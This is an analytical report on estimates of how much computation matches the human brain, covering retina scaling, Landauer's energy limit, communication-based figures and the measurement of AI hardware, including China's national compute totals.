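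Moravec's estimate also leaves out much of what the retina does. The retina anticipates the path of moving objects, adapts to changes in light, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. The rest of the brain may also need more compute for its size than the retina, since it has more connections and feedback and probably learns more. Moravec replied that the retina has probably evolved to do more computation for its size than average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Several of the retina experts Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

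### Why newer retina models give higher figures

More recent models of the retina use far more compute. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network to predict how a salamander's ganglion cells respond to natural images. Its predictions correlated with the cells' real responses at more than 0.7, close to the 0.8 that Carlsmith gives for the retina's own reliability. In 2017, Batty and colleagues used a two-layer network on primate cells and captured about 80% of the explainable variation in their responses.

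Carlsmith calculates that the salamander network needs about 1e7 FLOP/s per ganglion cell and the primate network about 1e8, compared with Moravec's figure of 1,000. For a retina with a million ganglion cells, the two networks would need 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s. Scaling these up by the factors in the table gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Much of the increase comes from a change in the task. Moravec estimated the compute needed to detect edges and movement, while the newer networks predict the firing of individual cells. A machine may not need to reproduce that firing in order to see.

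The compute per cell also depends on how many cells share a network. Most of the salamander network's computation happens in its first layer, which processes the image once for all the cells. Predicting one cell takes about 2e10 FLOP/s, and predicting 2,500 takes only 2.2e10. The compute per cell could therefore be anywhere from 1e7 to 2e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith used the lowest value but had no clear way to choose. For the primate network, he assigned all the compute to a single cell, which would be too high if several cells can share the network.

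These networks may also be larger than they need to be. EfficientNet-B2, a network that labels photographs, needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. That is half what the salamander network needs, even though EfficientNet-B2 takes much larger, colour images and recognises the objects in them. But the retina models were trained on a narrow range of images and do not adapt to changes in light, so a complete model might need more compute. Carlsmith treats the retina models as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 1e17 FLOP/s.

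### Image recognition, speech and translation

A functional estimate can also start from image classifiers. EfficientNet-B2 includes the correct label among its top five predictions about 95% of the time on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. People do about as well and can recognise roughly ten images a second.

To get from there to a brain figure, Carlsmith needs two more numbers. One is the share of the brain's capacity that goes into recognising images. The other is how much more compute a classifier would need to match human vision fully, since people know many more categories and cope better with unfamiliar pictures. He tries three combinations:

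| Share of the brain's capacity | Extra compute for human-level recognition | Brain figure (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

Both numbers are guesses, and Carlsmith says he more or less made up the factor of 1,000. The share of the brain is the weaker of the two because it may not have a true value. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Networks trained to label images predict about half of the explainable activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing, so the brain and the networks seem to have something in common. But in mice, the V1 neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements.

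The choice of classifier affects the estimate as much as the share of the brain it is matched to. A blog post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, matches all of V1, about 0.3% of the brain's neurons, with a larger classifier, CoAtNet-7. CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6e12 FLOP per image, which gives 8e15 FLOP/s for the brain. EfficientNet-B2 needs 1e9 FLOP per image, so the same calculation would give only 3e12 FLOP/s. The post concedes that the match with V1 is not valid, because the visual cortex also handles movement and assembles a scene from many brief glimpses.

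Eric Drexler applied the method to other tasks in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. The speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 needs about 1e9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler assumed that people use more than 0.1% of the brain to recognise speech, which puts the whole brain below 1e12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needs about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. If translation uses 1% of the brain, the whole brain runs at about 1e13 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that computers running at 1e15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity".

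Drexler's conclusion would hold even with large errors in the share of the brain assigned to each task. Deep Speech 2 would imply a brain figure above 1e15 only if speech recognition took less than a millionth of the brain, or about 100,000 neurons' worth. For translation, the limit is 0.01%, or 10 million neurons' worth. A more serious objection is that these programs did only part of the human task. A person can follow one speaker in a noisy room and also understand what the speaker is saying.

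AI systems of 2025 and 2026 can do much more, including programming and mathematics, so estimators can now compare whole jobs. People and machines work at different speeds, so the estimator should divide the machine's total compute on a job by the time a person would need. A language model uses about two FLOPs per active parameter (an adjustable number used to process the current token) for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a model with 1e11 active parameters processes a million tokens to finish a job that takes a programmer eight hours. It uses 2e17 FLOP, or 7e12 FLOP/s over the eight hours. If the job occupies a tenth of the programmer's brain, B is 7e13.

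The numbers in this example are made up, and AI companies rarely publish the real ones for their strongest models. As AI systems improve, estimators have less need to guess how much extra compute human-level performance takes. But they still have to guess what share of the brain does the machine's job, unless the machine can do everything a brain does. The estimate for the brain also falls, with no change in the brain itself, whenever someone finds a program that does the same job with less compute.

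### The energy limit

A limit estimate is an estimate of the most computation that the laws of physics allow on the brain's energy supply. It uses the physicist Rolf Landauer's 1961 result that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy.

A bit is a physical system that can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means putting it into one fixed state, such as 0, whatever it held before. This halves the number of microscopic arrangements the system could be in. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of possible arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. Halving W therefore lowers the entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, this takes heat equal to T times the gain in entropy:

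E = kT ln 2

Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3.0e-21 joules per bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

20 ÷ 3.0e-21 ≈ 7e21 bit erasures per second

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives a higher limit of 1.6e22, also for 20 watts at body temperature. He states the formula correctly but uses 1.3e-21 joules per bit, which is kT × 0.301. He appears to have used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), which makes his limit 2.3 times too high.

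The correction strengthens one of Sandberg's arguments. He considered a Hodgkin-Huxley model at every synapse, which would take 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse. His limit allowed 20 million operations per synapse per second, about 17 times that requirement, but with the right constant it allows only about seven times. If each FLOP erased eight bits, a computer running on the brain's energy at body temperature could not run the simulation.

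The brain's 20 watts also power processes other than signalling, such as making proteins. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.66 watts available for electrical spiking in the cortex and gets 1.2e21 operations per second.

### From erased bits to FLOPs

The energy limit applies to bit erasures, so converting it to FLOP/s requires further assumptions. An ordinary FLOP takes in two n-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least n bits unless the computer saves an input. In practice it erases more. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) considers n log n bits more realistic, and Carlsmith cites a study in which the most efficient digital design for multiplication erases 8n² bits.

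These differences greatly change the maximum FLOP/s. They also change the smallest number of brains that China's computing capacity could equal:

| Bits erased per FLOP | Maximum FLOP/s on 20 watts | Minimum number of brains in 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7e21 | 0.3 |
| 16 (one 16-bit number) | 4e20 | 5 |
| 512 (an 8-bit digital multiplication) | 1e19 | 220 |

But the brain is not known to perform FLOPs, and a computation can take many FLOPs without erasing any information. For example, factoring the product of two primes can take a great many FLOPs, but it need not erase any information because the product determines the primes. In theory, a computer can do any calculation with almost no erasure if it keeps enough intermediate results and later reverses its steps. If the brain worked like this, replacing it could take more than one FLOP for each bit it erased.

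The limit therefore applies to brain compute only if a single FLOP can replace each useful operation in the brain, and each operation erases at least one bit or uses as much energy as erasing one. Most of the experts Carlsmith consulted on this thought the limit was a safe upper bound, many by several orders of magnitude. The physicist Jess Riedel argued that the brain must discard a great deal of information, because it turns light from trillions of photons into simple decisions such as which way to dodge a rock. The brain's parts are also warm, noisy and wasteful. One spike in the cortex uses 1e10 to 1e11 times kT, while Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit is 0.69 times kT.

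Paul Christiano suggested a stricter limit based on ATP, the molecule that cells split to get most of their energy. The brain splits at most about 2e20 ATP molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that it needs to split at least ten to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put B below 2e19. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, was less sure and thought some processes in the brain might waste almost no energy.

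Carlsmith considers it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s. He finds the evidence that the brain wastes energy more convincing than Landauer's principle.

### How close the brain comes to the limit

Even if these assumptions hold, 7e21 FLOP/s is an upper bound. It would be a good estimate only if the brain were almost perfectly energy-efficient, and measurements suggest that it is not. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a study of blowflies in which visual processing used about 5e-14 joules per bit, about 17 million times Landauer's minimum.

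Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, estimated that computation in the human cortex takes 0.2 watts and long-distance communication takes more than 20 times as much. These figures count the energy that reaches cells as ATP, while the usual figure of 20 watts for the brain counts the energy in the glucose available to it. Their revised paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, lowers the estimate for computation to 0.1 watts and puts communication at 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much.

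They measure the results of computation in bits, not FLOPs. The 2020 version gives a rate of more than 7 bits per second per neuron, and both versions put a neuron's efficiency, in bits per joule, at about a hundred-millionth of the physical ideal. If only the 0.1 watts counted towards the brain's computation, the limit would fall from 7e21 to 3e19 erasures per second. The lower limit would depend on their definition of computation and cover only the cortex.

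*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy. The calculation is in the preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. It uses the preprint's own estimate of 6.24e18 FLOP/s for the brain and assumes that each FLOP erases 128 bits. This gives a minimum power of 2.37 watts, while the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication.

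The published paper treats this close match as support for its estimate of the brain's computing power, but that estimate is one of the inputs to the calculation. If the brain performed 1e15 FLOP/s, the same formula would give a minimum of 0.0004 watts, and the brain would use about 8,000 times that. Sandberg had already warned that you can get any answer you like by assuming a number of operations and then working out how much energy they require.

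### Estimates from communication

Moving data may be the brain's bottleneck, as it can be for large computers. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) therefore measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit of a supercomputer test. In the test, the machine builds a large network of points joined by links, called edges, and searches through it. The score is the number of edges it follows each second.

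Grace treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links, and counts each spike through a synapse as following one link:

1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS

Sequoia, the top machine on the test at the time, scored 2.3e13. By this measure, the brain was about 1 to 30 times as fast as Sequoia.

AI Impacts, where Grace worked, then converted TEPS into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers averaged 1.7 GTEPS per TFLOP/s, or 1.7 billion links for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, each TEPS would correspond to about 590 FLOP/s:

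0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS × 590 ≈ 1e16 to 4e17 FLOP/s

AI Impacts gives a slightly lower range, 0.9e16 to 33.7e16, because its calculation uses the median ratio of 1.9 instead of the average.

The ratio is the weakest part of the estimate, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio. Following links takes almost no floating-point arithmetic, so the ratio mostly reflects how much arithmetic capacity engineers had built into machines with a given communication speed. Christiano pointed out that older processors did less computation per unit of communication than newer ones. A sample of newer machines could therefore give a higher figure for the same brain.

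Computers also use energy differently from brains. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it, so the brain avoids much of this energy use and may balance computation and communication very differently.

Christiano thinks that the brain's communication still gives some information about its computation, because computing power that the brain's signals could not supply with data would bring little evolutionary benefit. He compared the brain with a single V100 graphics processor. He estimated that the brain sends roughly 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. The V100 moves 1e12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3e11 to and from other chips. The V100 therefore moves data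 10 to 300 times as fast as the brain, which might suggest that the brain computes no faster than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith did not check these figures. But the V100 comparison gives at most 1e14 FLOP/s, while the supercomputer ratio gives at least 100 times as much, so a few old supercomputers are not a reliable guide to the brain's ratio.

### How the estimates check one another

The methods together give almost any number of brains for China's 2,185 EFLOPS:

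| Starting point | Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Brains in 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina estimate, all scalings | 1e12 to 1e15 | 2.2 million to 2.2 billion |
| Network models of the retina | 1e16 to 1e20 | 22 to 220,000 |
| Image classifiers, Carlsmith's three cases | 1e13 to 3e17 | 7,300 to 220 million |
| Drexler's comparisons | below 1e15 | more than 2.2 million |
| Landauer's limit, one bit per FLOP | at most 7e21 | at least 0.3 |
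| Supercomputer communication ratio | 1e16 to 4e17 | 5,500 to 220,000 |

The energy limit can rule out very high brain estimates if its assumptions hold. AI Impacts lists estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom of 1e22 FLOP/s to emulate the brain's electrical activity in detail and 1e25 FLOP/s to include its chemistry. These could be right for simulating the brain, but both exceed the limit for matching what the brain can do. The limit from ATP is stricter. Even if each FLOP used only one ATP molecule, it would rule out the 1e21 to 2e21 FLOP/s that comes from imitating every neuron with the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues. Neither limit helps in choosing between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

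Functional estimates are a better cross-check on that range because they start from what machines can do rather than the details of neurons. Carlsmith calculates that image recognition would put the brain well above 1e17 only if matching 1% of V1 took about 1,000 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2 uses. He takes this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low. The network models of the retina are a less independent check because they also try to reproduce the firing of individual cells.

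The supercomputer ratio provides neither a bound nor an independent check. Like the mechanistic estimate, it starts from the number of spikes through synapses, but it multiplies that number by 590, where Carlsmith uses 1 to 100. If the true firing rate were ten times lower, both estimates would be ten times lower too, so their overlap between 1e16 and 1e17 is not evidence that either is right.

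## Measuring the machine side of the comparison

So far the brain figure has varied by many orders of magnitude while China's 2,185 EFLOPS has stayed fixed, but the machine figure is also a choice. Sharma's table of computing efficiency lists the US supercomputer El Capitan at 5.9e10 operations per joule and NVIDIA's B200, an AI chip, at about 4e13, nearly 700 times as many. Most of that gap arises because El Capitan's figure is a measured rate for 64-bit arithmetic, while the B200's is a theoretical maximum for 4-bit arithmetic that also counts operations the chip skips.

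### Number formats

FP64, FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are ways of storing a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Scientific simulations often need FP64 because small rounding errors build up over many steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move.

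NVIDIA lists the speed of Rubin, its 2026 AI chip, in ten rows, most of them for different formats. The table below combines figures from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. One TFLOPS is 1e12 FLOP/s.

| Format | Peak speed of one Rubin chip | Brains at 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
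| FP64 | 33 TFLOPS | 0.03 |
| FP64, matrix multiplication only | 200 TFLOPS | 0.2 |
| FP32 | 130 TFLOPS | 0.13 |
| FP16 | 4 PFLOPS | 4 |
| FP8 | about 17 PFLOPS | 17 |
| FP4, training | 35 PFLOPS | 35 |
| FP4, running a trained model | 50 PFLOPS | 50 |

The same chip can equal 50 brains or a thirtieth of one, depending on the number format used to measure its speed. No standard factor converts between formats, because designers decide how much of a chip to devote to each. Rubin is about 120 times as fast in FP16 as in ordinary FP64, while the processor in China's LineShine supercomputer is only four times as fast (241 TFLOPS in FP16 and 60 in FP64).

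### Dense and sparse peaks

If two of every four weights in a network are zero, NVIDIA's chips can skip the multiplications by those zeros and finish in half the time. The "sparse" peak counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, so it is twice the "dense" peak. Most networks don't have zeros in this pattern unless somebody prunes them to fit, so the dense peak is usually the better guide.

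The sparse figure is easy to use by accident. In a comment on Jesse's post about the brain's energy efficiency on the forum LessWrong, one reader took 624 TFLOPS from the datasheet of NVIDIA's older A100 chip. That is the chip's sparse FP16 peak, and its dense peak is 312 TFLOPS.

Sharma's figure for the B200 has a similar problem. At the chip's power of about 1 kilowatt, 4e13 operations per joule means 40 PFLOPS. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin's 50 PFLOPS is five times the speed of Blackwell, the B200's generation, which puts Blackwell at 10 PFLOPS dense and 20 sparse, so Sharma's figure is about twice what it should be. NVIDIA also sells its chips in pairs, so Sharma may have divided the speed of two chips by the power of one. Using 2e13 instead shrinks the range in the table from nearly 700 to about 340 and reverses Sharma's observation that Rubin does fewer FP4 operations per joule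 than Blackwell.

The fivefold gain over Blackwell may come from comparing a sparse peak for Rubin with a dense peak for Blackwell. Sharma labels Rubin's 50 PFLOPS as sparse. If that is right, the like-for-like gain is 2.5 times.

### Peak and sustained rates

A machine's theoretical peak is its number of arithmetic units multiplied by the number of operations each can finish per second. It assumes no unit ever waits for data. A sustained rate is the speed the machine achieves on an actual task.

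The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by a sustained rate, the speed at which they solve a very large set of linear equations in FP64. LineShine's 2.198 EFLOPS is such a rate (广东省高性能计算学会, *重磅登顶全球 TOP500！学会副理事长卢宇彤教授领衔“灵晟”超算刷新世界算力纪录*, 2026). China's total AI computing capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS is measured in FP16, so the two figures are not directly comparable. LineShine's FP64 rate is about a thousandth of that total, but if the machine runs four times as fast in FP16, as its processor's ratings suggest, it would reach about 8.8 EFLOPS, or one 250th of the total. Its peak rate would be higher still.

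For AI training, engineers use model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the FLOP/s that training actually uses divided by the hardware's theoretical peak. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, surveyed operators for its 2025 report *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*. It found that utilisation was generally low and that 40% to 50% counted as fairly good, though some operators exceeded 50% under particular conditions.

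Operators also advertise higher percentages that don't measure MFU. CAICT reports that the chip company Moore Threads reached 91% "linear speed-up" when training large models. This figure is the cluster's speed divided by the speed of one machine times the number of machines, so it counts only the losses from connecting them. If one machine runs at 45% of its peak and the cluster keeps 91% of that, the cluster's MFU is 41%.

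Running a trained model can use far less of the peak, because the chip often can't read weights from memory fast enough to keep its processors busy. Rubin can read 22 terabytes per second. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so the chip can read 4.4e13 weights per second, and each weight takes part in about two FLOPs for every token. If the chip serves one user at a time, it reaches about 9e13 FLOP/s, less than 0.2% of its 50 PFLOPS. To come near the peak, it would have to serve nearly 600 users at once and use each weight for all of them before reading the next. Real systems do group users, but the size of the group depends on demand and on how long users will wait.

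Sharma allows for all this by assuming that AI hardware delivers 1e12 FLOP per joule in sustained use. The B200's dense FP16 peak is about 2e12 FLOP per joule on Sharma's figures, so the assumption implies utilisation of about 50%, the top of CAICT's "fairly good" range.

### What the 2,185 EFLOPS counts

The English reports from Xinhua and Science and Technology Daily omit that the Chinese total is in FP16. A Chinese-language report from Xinhua (2026) gives the format and the total's growth over a year, 177%. That fits CAICT's FP16 figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025.

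The official figures don't specify whether the total is a peak or a sustained rate, or whether it is dense or sparse. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, defines computing power as the sum of general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing capacity in FLOPS, but gives no number format or basis of measurement. The total is almost certainly a sum of rated peaks, since nobody can benchmark every AI chip in a country. If operators reported sparse peaks, the dense total could be as low as half of 2,185.

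The ministry's older figures may not use the same format. The action plan equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Tianhe-2A's peak was about 0.1 EFLOPS in FP64, so five of them make 1 EFLOPS only in FP32. The plan's targets imply about 105 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2025. China had 788 EFLOPS by June of that year, but the first figure may be in 32-bit operations and the second in 16-bit.

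Official counts also disagree. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, put China's intelligent computing capacity at 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) at the end of June 2026, 10% above the ministry's figure for the same date. Hu said capacity had grown 50.9% since the end of 2025, which is consistent with the 1.59 million PFLOPS that the National Data Administration published for then. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, reports the 1.59 million figure as FP16, so the format doesn't explain the disagreement. Differences in which facilities each body counts might explain it.

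### Installed, connected and in use

Xinhua's English report also gave an "overall utilization rate" of 71.4% for computing facilities. The Chinese term, 上架率, refers to the use of racks, the cabinets that hold servers, not to how much of the time the chips are busy. Beijing Municipal Government's *名词解释*, a glossary for data-centre policy, defines it as racks in use divided by total racks. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) translates it more clearly as "rack utilization rate", while the English translation of the action plan uses "availability rate".

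Multiplying 2,185 by 71.4% would be a mistake, because empty racks contain no chips and so were never counted in the total. The percentage also covers all computing facilities, not just those for AI, and a full rack can still be idle.

Connected capacity can also be mistaken for capacity in use. CGTN (2026) reported that China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity in FP16 at the end of March 2026, of which 1.37 million, or 73%, was connected to a national platform that monitors and dispatches computing resources. The platform can assign work to a connected chip, but the chip may be idle.

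There seems to be no published national figure for how much of the time AI chips are working. CAICT says that workloads vary widely between centres and that those built by local governments and state-owned investors have the most room for improvement. It also describes a centre in Ningbo with more than 80% of its capacity in use. To restate the total as a sustained rate, one therefore needs an assumption:

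sustained rate = rated peak × share of time in use × utilisation while in use

If every chip runs at 40% of its peak, the total is 874 EFLOPS, or 8.7e20 FLOP/s. This is a reasonable estimate of what the hardware could deliver if its owners kept it busy with well-tuned training. If the chips are busy half the time, which is a guess, the average rate falls to 437 EFLOPS.

| What is counted | EFLOPS | Brains at 1e15 FLOP/s |
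|---|---|---|
| Hu's total | 2,400 | 2.4 million |
| Ministry's total | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| Ministry's total, if it was a sparse peak | 1,093 | 1.1 million |
| All chips in use at 40% of the ministry's total | 874 | 870,000 |
| The same, with chips in use half the time | 437 | 440,000 |

Electricity use provides another way to estimate a sustained rate. Sharma starts with the 4.7e10 watts that the world's data centres used on average in 2024, divides by 1.3 to remove cooling and other overheads, and assumes that 5% to 30% of the rest went to AI. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, this gives 1.8e21 to 1.1e22 FLOP/s for the whole world. Anyone with data on the electricity use of China's AI centres could check the Chinese figure by reversing the calculation. A sustained 8.7e20 FLOP/s would take about 0.9 gigawatts at the chips, or 1.1 gigawatts with overheads, and more if Chinese chips are less efficient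 than Sharma assumes.

### Rates and totals

All the figures above are rates, in FLOP/s, but developers usually describe a training run by its total, in FLOP. The total is the rate multiplied by the time, so the two can't be compared directly, just as a speed can't be compared with a distance. The notation makes this easy to miss, because "FLOPs" can be a plural and "FLOPS" a rate. Jesse's post used the confusing plural until a commenter pointed this out.

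Jesse complained about a similar error. People who call the brain far more efficient than AI often compare the energy it takes to train a model with the power it takes to run a waking brain. As Jesse put it, "These two things don't even have the same units."

To get a total for the brain, the same commenter suggested multiplying Carlsmith's FLOP/s by about a billion seconds, or roughly 32 years:

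1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

According to CAICT, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100 chips for 100 days. At 312 TFLOPS per chip and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the training run's total is 2.7e25 FLOP, or 27 times the lifetime figure above.

Developers rarely publish the totals for their newest models, so a ratio for 2026 has to be built from assumptions. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 Blackwell chips for 100 days (8.64e6 seconds), again at 40% of a dense FP16 peak of about 2 PFLOPS each:

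100,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 = 8e19 FLOP/s

8e19 FLOP/s × 8.64e6 seconds ≈ 7e26 FLOP

The run equals about 700 lifetimes of brain compute if a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, about 70,000 at 1e13, and about seven at 1e17. CAICT reports that the compute used to train leading models grows 4.1-fold a year. Three years of that growth from GPT-4, released in 2023, would give 1.9e27 FLOP, or 1,900 lifetimes at 1e15 FLOP/s.

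While it trains, the cluster also equals 80,000 brains, because its rate is 8e19 FLOP/s. Both counts are correct, because 80,000 brains working for 100 days do as much computation as 700 brains working for 32 years. But comparing the cluster's 8e19 FLOP/s with the lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP makes the cluster appear to fall short of a single brain by a factor of 12,500. That figure is the number of seconds, about three and a half hours, that the cluster needs to do as many operations as a brain does in 32 years. China's hardware, at a sustained 8.7e20 FLOP/s, would need 19 minutes.

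One lifetime may also be the wrong total. Jesse compared training with evolution instead, and estimated that the evolution of social insects took 1e38 to 1e44 FLOP, compared with about 3e23 for training GPT-3. Another commenter argued that one lifetime is far too little for a skill like championship Go, because thousands of people must train for each one who becomes a champion. Somebody replied that Go professionals also learn to cook, file taxes and see in three dimensions during those years. The lifetime figure is the simplest of these totals and at least covers one brain learning what one person knows.

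### Machines measured in neurons

Neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of spiking neurons, are measured in neurons and synapses. Pereira (2025), in *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, describes Darwin Monkey, a 960-chip machine from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab that simulates more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses on about 2,000 watts. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons. Pereira gives no FLOP/s figure for either machine.

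A neuron count can't be converted into FLOP/s until somebody specifies the neuron model. The three models that Carlsmith scaled up to the brain give very different results for 2 billion neurons:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for Darwin Monkey |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100 | 2e11 |
| Izhikevich | 10,000 | 2e13 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,000,000 | 2e15 |

These figures are the compute an ordinary computer would need to update the same number of neurons in real time, excluding synapses. The machine's estimated efficiency also depends on the neuron model. It is equivalent to 1e12 FLOP per joule with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, the same as Sharma's figure for AI hardware, and a hundredth of that with Izhikevich neurons.

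Darwin Monkey has about 2% as many neurons as a human brain but only 0.01% to 0.1% as many synapses, because its neurons have about 50 synapses each, while human neurons have 1,000 to 10,000. Carlsmith's estimate depends mostly on synapses, so the synapse count is a better measure than the neuron count of what fraction of a brain the machine can simulate.

### Which machine figure fits which brain figure

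A brain figure is an amount of computation that somebody has to deliver, so it belongs with a sustained rate, not a theoretical peak.

The right number format depends on how the estimator arrived at the brain figure:

| Brain figure | Matching machine figure |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic, counting spikes through synapses | 8-bit |
| Mechanistic, with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | FP32 or FP64, as the simulation requires |
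| Functional | The format in which the program does the task well |
| Landauer's limit | The format assumed when converting bits to FLOPs |
| Supercomputer communication ratio | FP64, the format of the supercomputers' ratings |

The 8-bit match follows from Carlsmith's guess that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough for synapses. FP4 would be too coarse if a synapse has about 26 distinguishable strengths. For mechanistic estimates, the FP16 total therefore understates what China's hardware could do, at least on chips with faster 8-bit arithmetic. Sharma estimates that halving the number of bits gives a two- to fourfold gain.

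If every chip in China ran twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, the sustained rate would rise from 874 EFLOPS to about 1,750. Older chips may gain nothing, so the true figure is probably between the two. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, China's hardware would then equal 0.9 to 1.7 million brains when fully in use, compared with 2.2 million from the headline figure. The headline figure is fairly close only because it uses a peak rate, which is too high, and a 16-bit format, which is too low, and these errors partly offset each other. An estimate based on a sparse FP4 peak would not have this offset, and a low figure for the brain's compute would multiply the exaggeration.

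## Collecting and combining the published estimates

There are dozens of published estimates of brain-equivalent compute, and they need to be sorted before they are averaged into a single figure. An average is useful only if the estimates share a unit, answer the same question and are reasonably independent of one another, and the unsorted estimates meet none of these conditions.

### Sixteen estimates

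Many lists of brain estimates go back to *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In it, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed earlier estimates alongside their own. AI Impacts reprints their list but warns that it has not reviewed the estimates and that some do not look credible. Carlsmith drew on the same list and added later work.

A single article can supply several estimates. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, made three. He got 1e16 operations per second by counting synapses and 1e12 to 1e14 by scaling up from the retina. For the third, he calculated that moving a nerve impulse one millimetre along an insulated fibre takes about 5e-15 joules, so a brain with 10 watts available for this could do it at most 2e15 times a second. He converted millimetres to synapse operations by reasoning that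 a person recognises an image in a tenth of a second, during which a signal travels about 100 millimetres and can cross at most 100 synapses, or one per millimetre. He concluded that the brain performs between 1e13 and 1e16 operations per second.

The table also includes figures from the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Max Tegmark, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, and Martins and colleagues. Many of the inputs come from Carlsmith's quotations or summaries.

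| Estimate | Method | Main inputs | Result | Unit, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, 1958 | Signals per neuron | 1e10 neurons × 14 signals per second | 1.4e11 | bits |
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapse count, retina and energy | 1e15 synapses × 10 spikes per second; 10 watts ÷ 5e-15 joules | 1e13 to 1e16 | operations |
| Mead, 1990 | Synapses × firing rate | 1e16 synapses × 10 | 1e16 | "complex operations" |
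| Moravec, 1998 | Retina | 1e9 × 100,000 | 1e14 | instructions |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses × firing rate | 5e14 synapses × 100 × 5 bits | 1e17 | operations |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Synapses × firing rate | 1e14 synapses × 200 | 2e16 | calculations |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Function of brain regions | Programs for hearing and a model of the cerebellum, scaled up | 1e14 to 1e15 | calculations |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Synapses × firing rate, with dendrites | 1e16 synaptic events × 1,000 | 1e19 | calculations |
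| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation | Parts × FLOPs × time steps | 1e15 to 1e43 | FLOPs |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | Synapses × firing rate, with learning and firing decisions | 2.4e14 synapses × 5 × about 50 FLOPs | 6e16 | FLOPs |
| Martins and colleagues, 2012 | Information in spikes | 4.3e15 spikes × about 13 bits | 5.5e16 | bits |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Dendrites and other mechanisms | Extra computation inside each neuron | 1.1e21 | FLOPs |
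| Tegmark, 2017 | Synapses × firing rate | 1e15 synapses × 1 | 1e15 | FLOPs |
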